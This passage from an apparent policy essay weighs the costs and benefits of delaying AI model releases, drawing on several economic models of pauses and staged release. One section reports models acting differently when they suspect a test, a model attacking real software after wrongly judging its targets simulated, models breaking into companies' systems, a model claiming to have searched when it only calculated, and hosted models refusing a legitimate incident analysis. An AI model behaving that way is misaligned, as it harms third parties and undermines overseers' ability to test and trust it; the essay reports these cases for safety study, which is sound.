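In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) studies a more drastic wait, in which a company stops improving its models for a while but keeps the current one in use. In Gan's main scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at everything, and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Some of the danger comes from running the current model and some from each step to a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both.

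The value of pausing for a month is then:

(monthly growth in safety knowledge × danger still ahead) − danger from the current model during the month

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, a scale on which a 75 percent chance of catastrophe is 1.386. At the start, safety knowledge grows by about 0.086 a month, so a one-month pause lowers the hazard by 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119. The current model adds only 0.00235 to the hazard during that month, which leaves a net reduction of about 0.117.

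The value of learning during a pause falls as development goes on. By a late stage, the current model is itself dangerous to keep running, and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer. How soon a pause stops being worthwhile depends on how the company uses its computing power.

| Computing during the pause | Hazard saved per month at the start | When pausing starts to add risk |
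|---|---|---|
| Safety research keeps its usual share | 0.117 | Month 15.9 |
| Capability research's share moves to safety | 0.255 | Month 16.7 |
| Everything goes to customers | About 0.057 | Month 14.8 |

Moving the computing power into safety research lets the company learn 2.16 times as fast, which more than doubles the value of an early month of waiting. But it extends the period in which waiting is useful by less than a month, because by the end of that period the current model is so dangerous that even fast learning barely makes up for the risk of keeping it running.

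These figures show how the value of a pause changes with its timing, given Gan's assumptions, but they are not evidence that a pause would work this well. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then chose the speed of learning so that a year-long pause at the start would cut the 75 percent to 40 percent, the project's guess for a strict safety regime. Gan describes the magnitudes as judgments, not estimates.

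Pausing early is not always best, because stronger models might make safety research more productive, and lessons from weak models might not carry over to strong ones. If research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time for a 12-month pause moves to just after month 9. That later pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, which is not much more than the 44.8 points from an immediate pause.

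If safety research teaches nothing, a pause only prolongs the danger from the current model. An exception can arise when the company's stock of computing keeps growing. A 12-month pause at the start would then lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the company would have more computing afterwards and would get through the most dangerous stages faster. A pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the chance of catastrophe. Gan warns that the exception depends on fast progress not being disproportionately dangerous, but many supporters of waiting believe it is.

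The model also shows that a company that pauses for a set time knows when it will finish, but its risk depends on how well the research went. A limit on monthly risk instead caps the risk and makes the length of the delay depend on the research. In Gan's scenario, a limit that causes a 12-month delay if safety research is as productive as assumed would cause a 25-month delay if the research were half as productive, and a 52-month delay if it were a quarter as productive.

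Amodei's wait would teach less per month than Gan's pause because capability research would continue with older models. Anthropic does move in the direction Gan favours by exempting safety staff from its own wait.

### Flaws that testers find in hours, and models that suspect a test

Testers can find some flaws quickly. According to a British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, expert testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed only minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, and several hours for a model one generation later. They found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested. Developers need time to repair this kind of flaw, but a longer search for it would add little.

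Other flaws may stay hidden because a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was under evaluation, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behaviour, but Anthropic has evidence that Mythos 5.2 sometimes does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that the company examined the model's internal activity during behavioural audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little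 about how large the effect was, or even whether it made the model behave better or worse.

A model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nobody real will get hurt. The second possibility has some support from an incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during an AISI test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

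Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test. In the worked example, *k* is close to zero for any flaw that a model shows only when it thinks the situation is real, so 60 more days of the same test would not find that flaw.

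### Simulating a release before it happens

One remedy is to make the test look like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this.

1. Researchers take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model and remove identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
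3. Automated graders look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
4. After the release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations to see how good their predictions were.

They tried this on four releases, using about 1.3 million conversations. The method largely solved the problem of recognisable tests. When they asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it identified at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from traditional tests. It labelled about 5 percent of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of simulated ones.

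The simulation was also better at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. Among misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right 92 percent of the time. OpenAI's older test, which used prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54 percent of the time on the same categories, little better than chance.

Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums but acts as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, and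 engineers may be able to remove those differences.

More realistic simulation will not by itself reveal very rare failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Testers would need about 30 million conversations for a 95 percent chance that it appears at least once, and they would also need a grader that detects it. Old conversations also cannot show how people will use abilities that no earlier model had.

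Agents are harder to simulate because a simulated coding agent needs simulated files and tools. Williams and colleagues tested a way to supply these, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. In the best version, another model did no better than guessing at telling the real sessions from the simulated ones. A company could use such a simulation to check a model before internal deployment, when it has no customer conversations with that model to learn from.

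How long testing takes depends mainly on computing power and staff. One company might run a million simulated conversations in a few days, while another spends 60 days on a few thousand. If lawmakers want companies to learn something from a wait, they would do better to specify the amount and kind of testing than the number of days.

### When the search takes months

Some evidence takes far longer to surface than the proposed 60- or 90-day waits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests that a partner had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which staff discovered in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

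Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It could have run a wider search at any time after January, so it learned nothing from the seven months themselves and was helped instead by an outsider's interest in the records.

These incidents also show that testing can do harm. Even before deployment, a model can affect the outside world if its test environment is badly isolated. The danger is greatest in hacking tests, where testers switch off safeguards to see what the model can do. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident and could resume most testing only around the end of September. Much of a 60-day wait during that time could have passed without those tests. A waiting rule could avoid this by pausing the wait whenever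 essential testing stops.

The best wait in the worked example falls from 72 days to about 11 if half of the possible flaws are easy to find and half are hard. As before, a flaw would do harm equal to 10,000 days of benefit, and the overall chance of one is 2 percent. Testing finds half of the easy flaws in two days but takes 600 days to find half of the hard ones. After 11 days it has found nearly all the easy flaws, and it finds the hard ones too slowly to justify keeping the model from users any longer.

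That conclusion reverses if the harm is much greater. If the harm equals 200,000 days of benefit, the best wait is about two years, because even slow progress on the hard flaws is worth the delay. A company worried about catastrophe therefore needs either a wait far longer than 60 days or a quicker way to find the hard flaws.

### Learning from a small release

One way to learn about a model faster than by waiting is to put it into real use, which a company can do without releasing it to everyone. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting, which delays the gains from a technology, from learning by doing, which risks spreading a dangerous technology that nobody can recall. Finding some side effects takes both, because they appear only after enough people have used a technology for long enough. In a staged release, a developer expands access in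 steps and checks the results before each one.

Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, models when a business deciding whether to deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait would do better to run the pilot than to wait. Suppose full deployment would cost the business $10 million, and next year's AI will be worth either $8 million or $16 million to it, with equal chances. If the business waits, it will deploy only in the good case, so waiting is worth $3 million on average (half of 6). Now suppose a pilot would teach its staff to get 50 percent more value out of any AI they use. Next year's AI would then be worth $12 million or $24 million, and the business would gain $8 million on average (half of 2 plus half of 14). It should run the pilot if the pilot costs less than the $5 million difference.

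A developer's pilot differs because it puts other people at risk, but the worked example can be adapted to include that risk. Suppose a flaw would do harm equal to 10,000 days of benefit, and the developer gives 5 percent of its customers access for 30 days. Also suppose that real use exposes 75 percent of flaws in that time, and that a flaw does 5 percent of its full harm during the trial.

- Expected harm with immediate release: 0.02 × 10,000 = 200
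- Expected harm with the trial first: 0.02 × (500 + 0.25 × 10,000) = 60
- Benefit lost by the other customers: 0.95 × 30 = 28.5

The trial gains about 112 days of benefit (200 − 60 − 28.5), compared with 41 for the best complete hold in the original example. Much of the advantage comes from assuming that real use finds flaws faster than testing does. That is plausible for OpenAI's long-task model but would not be true of every fault.

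The calculation also assumes that harm grows with the number of users, which is reasonable for bad medical advice. But if one user could do the full damage with a biological weapon, or if the model could do it alone, a small trial might cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. For those dangers, the developer has to rely on isolated tests and, if the worry is misuse, on giving access only to users it trusts.

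The choice of users also determines what a trial can teach. Tewari points out that advice to "start small" is incomplete unless the lessons carry over to full scale. A trial with fifty law firms would reveal little about how criminals might use a model, and even Patel's 90 days of public use would be a poor test of a model's work on its successor. Before internal deployment, a more informative sequence would let the model write code that people review, then run experiments in isolation, and only later work on the next model's training data.

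Koh and Sanguanmoo offer a theoretical reason for regulating the speed of such steps. In their model, a regulator knows less than the company and suspects that the company will take too much risk. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology itself, given what it knows, and sets that speed as the maximum. This cap lets a company with private bad news go more slowly, and it stops a company that keeps the profits and leaves others with the harm from going faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee.

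Their limit changes as evidence arrives, so it supports staged release better than it supports a fixed 60-day wait. It assumes a regulator who wants what is best for society. A regulator who fears blame for visible disasters would set the limit too low, and critics say the FDA is too cautious for the same reason. Their model also assumes that use of a technology can never shrink once it has spread, but the developer of a hosted AI model can cut off access if a trial goes badly. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should therefore finish its trials on a hosted version first.

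## How the costs of delay are counted

Working out how long a company should wait requires an estimate of what people lose each day without the new model. Supporters of early release and of waiting reach very different estimates, mainly because they compare the new model with different alternatives.

### What each side counts

People who favour release count the deaths and lost income from each month without better medicine, science and services, much as critics of the drug lag do. They also count the developer's lost revenue and the hospitals and banks that have to defend their computers with weaker tools.

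Those who favour waiting reply that people already have other models. Suppose a hospital's current model spots 90 of every 100 tumours on its scans and the new one would spot 92. On this view, holding the new model back means missing two more tumours in every 100, not 92 more.

They then weigh that loss against the harm avoided and the trust preserved. Amodei argues that trust has practical effects. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in it. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission.

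The loss from delaying a new model should be measured against what existing models can already do. That loss can still be large, because if no earlier model could do a task, the whole benefit is new. Harm must be measured the same way. If hackers can already get equally good help from a rival's model, holding this one back prevents very little harm.

### Late release, late research and late progress

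If a company delays one public release by 60 days, its customers go without that model's improvements for that time, but research inside the company can continue. That research may speed up if researchers use the computing power that was meant for customers.

If the company instead waits 60 days before using each new model for research, customers can have the model immediately but must wait longer for its successors.

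Other proposals would slow progress as a whole. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Larsen and Dean propose a cap on research computing that would delay progress by about a year, while customers could get more service. In one of their examples, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's computing, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent.

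| What the company delays | What customers lose at first | Estimated delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| One public release, by 60 days | The new model's improvements | Little or none |
| Use of each new model for research, by 60 days | Nothing | About 126 days |
| All capability research, through a 15 percent cap on computing | Nothing; they may gain | About a year |

The announced length of a delay can therefore be a poor guide to its cost. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

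### Why a 60-day wait might cost 126 days

The 126 days come from Gould and Bostock, who used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposed wait. A 14-day wait, like the one Anthropic is trying, would delay superintelligence by 37 days, less than half of the 84 days Häggström allowed when he assumed all progress would stop during each wait.

Research is delayed by longer than a single wait because the rule applies to one model after another. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers using a model two months out of date work at 80 percent of the speed they would reach with the newest one. Research that would have taken 16 months then takes 20, so a two-month wait for each model causes a four-month delay. The delay would be longer if researchers couldn't keep working with the previous model during each wait.

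Longer waits also add less delay per day of waiting. The 14-day wait adds about 2.6 days of delay for each day, and the 60-day wait adds 2.1. One likely reason is that when progress slows, a model of a given age is closer to the newest one.

Lifland's own estimates are similar but not an independent check, because they come from the same project's modelling. His ranges are wide, but at the median he expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, his median estimates are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

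Several assumptions could change the answer:

- **Which models the rule covers.** Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's rule would exempt small improvements.
- **How far AI research leads to other abilities.** The forecasting model treats the step from automated AI research to AI that beats top experts at almost everything as one more research milestone. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people who expect slower progress dispute this step. They think AI companies will also need data from other fields, which faster AI research cannot supply by itself.
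- **How quickly AI's judgement improves.** In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the model so that AI gets better more slowly at judging whether a gain on a test will be useful in the real world. That one change moved the forecast for AI that beats top experts from June 2027 to February 2029.
- **How much researchers depend on the newest model.** If extra computing explains most of the recent acceleration, taking away the newest assistant will slow research less.

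Slower progress would not necessarily make the 126-day estimate too high. A two-month-old model would be closer to the newest one, so using it would set back each month of research less, but the waits would continue for more months.

### Bostrom's count in lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates how much people might lose from a delay, counting only those alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. The disease is mostly ageing. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, and he assumes that safe superintelligence would let doctors restore the old to youthful health.

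He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching then increases life expectancy if:

(1 − chance that everyone dies) × 1,400 > 40

The gamble passes this test even if the chance that everyone dies is 97 percent. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

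Most of the paper concerns when to launch. Waiting allows safety research to reduce the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe at the start, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), then:

best delay in years = ln(*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)) / *r*

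If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. The formula gives these delays:

| Chance of catastrophe at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

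As with the best wait for a single model, very fast and very slow progress both favour a short delay.

When Bostrom adds complications to the model, caring less about the distant future makes a longer wait better. So does the reluctance most people feel to risk the life they have for a much longer one. If life after superintelligence would be much happier as well as longer, launching sooner is better.

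The timing of the wait also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, with a burst of progress lasting weeks or months and then about a year of fairly fast work. He therefore advises developing the system quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. In Gan's model of a pause, by contrast, the early months were the most valuable. Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly about when researchers learn fastest.

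Bostrom also prefers basing the launch decision on test results rather than fixing a date, because this allows a quick launch after good results and a longer delay after bad ones. That favours a hold that depends on evidence over a fixed waiting period, as long as the decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

### Applying the 170,000 deaths to each kind of delay

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day applies only to a delay that postpones superintelligence. If the AI Futures Project delayed it from 2027 to 2040, nearly 800 million people would die in the meantime. About 21 million would die during a 126-day delay. It would be a mistake to multiply the daily figure by 60 for a 60-day hold on one public release, because research would continue and superintelligence would arrive at about the same time.

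Even the 21 million is an upper limit, because superintelligence could not prevent every death from its first day and might cause a catastrophe instead. Bostrom expects models just short of superintelligence to reduce death rates slowly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then time to reach most of the world.

The 126-day delay would be worthwhile by Bostrom's criteria even if it made the launch only slightly safer. In his simplest timing model, if the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, the average person would lose about nine years of expected life to the delay, because nearly 1 percent of people would die during it and miss the chance of living another 1,400 years. The delay would make up for this loss if it reduced the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 19.3 percent.

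That calculation overstates the cost of a short delay. It uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which Bostrom chose to match an average of 40 remaining years. The world's actual death rate is only about 0.75 percent a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are not yet old. At that rate, a reduction from 20 to 19.8 percent would be enough.

By this count, the greater danger is that a temporary delay becomes permanent. In the same model, a 1 percent chance of never launching takes about 11 years of expected life from the average person, more than the 126 days do. Bostrom lists permanence among the ways a pause could go wrong, along with driving research into secret or military projects. wolajacy (2026) gives an economic reason to fear it in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*: progress depends on huge investment, which might not return once a pause had frightened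 investors away. A full pause could plausibly have that effect, but a rule that lets companies keep selling their newest models is much less likely to.

### People who are not yet born

The main objection to Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out future generations. If everyone dies, nobody else will ever be born, whereas a delay only makes a good future start later. If people would otherwise live well for another million years, a 126-day delay would lose about one part in three million of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by about one in three million. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom showed that even very long delays can be right for someone who counts future people equally.

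He does not present *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a complete answer. In his preface to the forum version, he says that he left the analysis of extinction risk for future work and that other important factors also matter. In the discussion of the paper, he added that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, introduced the paper under a heading with the words "we should go for it", though the paper concludes that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

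In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing towards superintelligence, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is among the people whose lives Bostrom counts, and he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

Defenders of the narrower count can point out that governments seldom give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. But existing people care about more than their own survival. Many want their children to live long and do not want humanity to end. Bostrom accepts that concern for children favours waiting, though he notes that concern for elderly parents favours haste.

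Existing people also differ in how early a launch they should want, which an average over everyone hides. Bostrom reckons that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time left to wait.

The choice of whom to count could also affect how developers behave. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity as a whole might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but people who care only about their own survival should accept more. Giving these people better safety techniques might not make the world much safer, because they could use the improvement to launch sooner.

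### Taking computing from customers or from research

A company can support safety work in ways other than delaying progress. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether extra computing for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. The company in this model starts with 50 percent of its computing in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. As in Gan's model of a pause, capability research takes 18 months at full speed.

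If the computing comes from customers' share, they get less service during those 18 months, but each new model arrives on time. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models. Gan assumes that research speed varies with the square root of computing, so halving the research share reduces speed to about 71 percent. The company then finishes 4.1 months late. The delay would be 7.5 months if the company's total computing were not doubling every six months.

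Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. In Gan's main comparison, taking a unit of computing from capability research therefore reduces danger 25 percent more than taking it from customers. But the slowdown also delays the point when the company finishes that research and can give the computing to customers. Which source involves the smaller loss for the same reduction in danger depends on how much of that computing customers could then use.

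| Customers' share of computing after research finishes | Danger avoided per unit of lost service, if customers pay | Danger avoided per unit of lost service, if research pays |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (they can use everything research frees) | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% (they can use none of it) | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Taking computing from customers costs less than taking it from research if the customers' later share is above 63.5 percent, and more if it is below.

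Gan finds that the company can gain a lot of safety without delaying any model. If customers give up services worth about two months of the average level, and the company does most of the extra safety computing at the start, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. Starting from 25 percent, it falls to 14. In the 75 percent case, the best rule Gan tested that also slows research lowers the chance by less than one more percentage point.

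However, Gan's starting shares may not match those of a real company. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that share, Gan finds that taking computing from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the computing this frees. The answer also changes if society wants much more safety, because each further cut hurts customers more than the last.

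Delay can even free up computing for serving customers. In the companion paper on pauses, Gan shows that a company starting a year late could follow the same research path with one-eighth of its computing instead of half, because its total computing would have quadrupled. It would still reach every milestone a year late.

These results depend on the same assumptions about risk and learning as Gan's model of a pause. Gan measures services with an index of computing and model quality, so a chatbot's jokes count as much as a hospital's diagnoses if they use the same computing. Someone who thinks AI will mostly save lives would count taking computing from customers and delaying better models as greater losses.

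### Lost profits

A company that has to postpone a launch might calculate its loss as the profit it would have made now minus the profit it expects after the delay. This can exaggerate the loss, because the company can still cancel the launch if conditions get worse.

Suppose a launch costs $100 million and is worth $130 million today, for a profit of $30 million. After a 60-day hold, it will be worth either $150 million or $90 million, with equal chances. The average is $120 million, so the simple method gives an expected profit of $20 million after the hold and puts the cost of the hold at $10 million. But the company would not launch if the value fell to $90 million. Its expected profit after the hold is therefore $25 million (half of $50 million), and the hold costs it $5 million.

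If launching today were worth only $122 million, the company would make $22 million by launching now, but could expect $25 million by waiting. It would wait anyway, so the hold would cost it nothing.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises*, proves a general version of this for companies that a court has temporarily barred from using a piece of software. If launching immediately would have been best, the true loss from the delay lies between zero and the simple lost-profit figure. The proof assumes that the delay does not change the value of the launch, so it leaves out customers whom a rival wins permanently.

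AI companies can change their plans while a release is on hold, as OpenAI did when it held GPT-6.1 Astra and released a later version instead. The profit it had expected from the original launch would therefore be a poor measure of what the hold cost.

The developer's lost profit also differs from society's loss, because if a customer buys from a rival during the hold, the rival gains some of what the developer loses.

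### A ledger for one 60-day hold

In an example with invented figures, a company finishes a model and holds its public release for 60 days while the previous model stays on sale. The new model would make users $10 million a day better off than the old one, after subtracting what they pay for it. There is a 1 percent chance that it has a serious flaw, which would do $60 billion of harm. The hold gives testers time to find and fix half of such flaws.

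| Who gains or loses | Why | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 60 days without the improvements | −600 |
| The company | Lost profit | −100 |
| Rivals | Profit from customers who switch | +40 |
| Hospitals and other targets of hackers | Break-ins the new model would have prevented | −150 |
| The company | Extra testing and repairs | −20 |
| People the flaw would have harmed | Harm avoided (1% × ½ × $60 billion) | +300 |
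| **Total** | | **−530** |

On these figures, the company should release the model. Giving hospitals early access might reduce their loss from $150 million to $30 million, but the hold would still cost $410 million more than it gained. Leaving out the company's lost profit would not change the conclusion either.

The result does depend on the chance of a flaw. If the chance were 3 percent, the hold would avoid $900 million in harm, $70 million more than it would cost. The break-even chance is about 2.8 percent. Testers would find it very hard to tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent one. In the tests Bostrom modelled, even risks of 10 and 20 percent were hard to tell apart.

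The result also depends on counting only the value the new model adds over the old one. Suppose the old model is worth $50 million a day to users and the new one $60 million. Counting the full $60 million would put users' loss from the hold at $3.6 billion instead of $600 million. The hold would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a flaw were above about 12.8 percent.

If the company also kept its staff from using each new model for research, the estimate would have to include the loss from reaching superintelligence later and the benefit of reaching it more safely. Either could be far larger than everything in the table. Both should be close to zero if the company only delays one public release.

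The work on delay supplies few of the figures needed for a full accounting. Gould and Bostock estimate time, Bostrom counts years of life, and Gan uses an index of services. None measures how much better off users are with a new model than with its predecessor, how many break-ins the new model prevents, or what public trust is worth. The table leaves out trust because any figure for it would be a guess.

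A company could measure the first of these directly. When Anthropic resumes general releases, for example, it could give the new model to a random half of its willing business customers a few weeks before the rest, and compare how much work the two groups complete. A similar comparison among hospital security teams would show how many more flaws teams find and fix with the new model. Neither comparison would help much in estimating the chance of a catastrophic flaw, which is too rare to show up in a few weeks of use.

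## What a wait achieves if others do not wait

If a developer postpones a release, a competitor may launch a similar model in the meantime, and the wait then achieves less than its length suggests. Postponing prostate cancer surgery is different, because what a patient gains by waiting does not depend on whether other patients wait too.

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and holds it for 60 days, and a competitor launches an equally capable one on 21 March. Customers and hackers go without the new abilities for 20 days instead of 60. For the other 40 days, the company loses customers by waiting, without keeping those abilities from anyone.

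The hold can still prevent harm from a fault in the company's own model, because a rival's launch doesn't spread that fault. But customers who switch to the rival may get a model that is more likely to be flawed. Suppose testing during the hold would cut the chance of a serious flaw from 2 percent to 1 percent, while the rival's model has a 4 percent chance of one. If the harm is proportional to the number of users, the hold reduces the expected harm only if fewer than a third of the customers switch.

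If a company waits before using a new model internally, it instead loses its position in research. A rival that uses its newest model from the first day will probably finish the next one sooner, and can then do the same with that one.

How much a wait achieves therefore depends on how far behind the others are. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The think tank Brookings puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier.

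### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the choice facing a company whose new model is useful for both attack and defence. The company can keep the model on its own servers, give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them with almost no safeguards.

Withholding the weights delays only people who cannot get a similar model another way. A state agency or a large criminal group may be able to steal the weights, buy access through a middleman or download a foreign model. It may also train its own model on a hosted model's answers (distillation). A small hospital usually cannot do any of these things.

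Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate *λ*. The chance that someone in the group still has none after *t* years is e^(−*λt*), so immediate publication would add:

added capability = usefulness × e^(−*λt*)

In Commey's illustrative starting case, capable attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for the model, and defenders take 1.43 years. After a year of withholding, about 61 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would have found one. Publication would have helped the remaining 39 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders, so withholding hurts defenders more than attackers if the model is equally useful to both.

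The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do. If defenders take eight months on average and attackers take five years, publication adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders. Publishing the weights also gives amateur attackers nearly the model's full power, because they have almost no other route to it.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how restrictions can slow defenders by keeping them from using strong models they have access to. Commey recounts that the company's response team wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own computers. Because the obstacle was the hosted models' safeguards, the case doesn't show that companies should publish the weights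 of their best models.

### When early access works

Early access gives defenders a head start only if they install their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the company publishes the weights. If defenders finish at rate *μ* and the early-access period lasts *T* years, the chance that a typical defender succeeds is:

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*T*))

Applied to a 60-day period, Commey's formula gives discouraging results unless defenders are quick.

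| Average time defenders need | Average time attackers need | 60 days of early access | One year | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (starting case) | 12.6 months | 31% | 70% | 72% |
| 2.4 months | 12.6 months | 52% | 84% | 84% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 6% | 11% | 11% |

In the starting case, extending early access from 60 to 90 days raises the chance from 31 to 42 percent. Keeping it at 60 days but doubling the defenders' speed raises the chance to 52 percent. A company that wants its delay to protect hospitals may achieve more by paying engineers to help install repairs than by waiting another month. Commey recommends tying early access to milestones, such as tested repairs and protected systems, instead of a fixed period.

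Early access followed by publication gives the best overall result in the starting case. It generally does best when amateur misuse is fairly serious, so delay prevents real harm, but wide defensive use is valuable enough to justify eventually publishing the weights. With less misuse, publishing immediately with safeguards is better. Keeping the model hosted is best when misuse is severe and capable attackers are slow to find substitutes.

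Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, early access in 31.3 percent, hosting in 18.3 percent and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8 percent. These percentages are not the probabilities that each option is best. Hosting's share rose from 7.7 to 32.3 percent when Commey widened the range of assumptions. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured how long real attackers or defenders take.

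The company's preference for hosting a model is also a poor guide to whether hosting delays attackers, because hosting brings in subscriptions and keeps customers dependent on the company either way.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Amodei thinks the United States has enough of a lead to slow down but not to stop. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he argued in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He fears that those projects would take less care over alignment and that, even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily. In November, Mowshowitz reports, Amodei said the American advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also backed three bills to restrict China's access to chips.

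Amodei also wrote in September that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. By his own rule, a lead of several months would not allow a delay that long. Either the lead would have to grow, or China would have to slow down as well.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) offers a way around this problem. Parrack argues that the United States' lead of several years in computing matters more than its lead of a few months in research. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally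 capable models.

An American company could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety and security, and still match its Chinese counterpart's research with less than a third of its own computing. It could use the rest to serve customers or run defences. If China put half of its computing into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over as China (8.5 units against 0.5).

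Parrack adds that companies might lose little time by slowing down. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A lead also matters little if a spy can copy it overnight, and slower development would give companies time to improve their security.

Parrack lists three objections:

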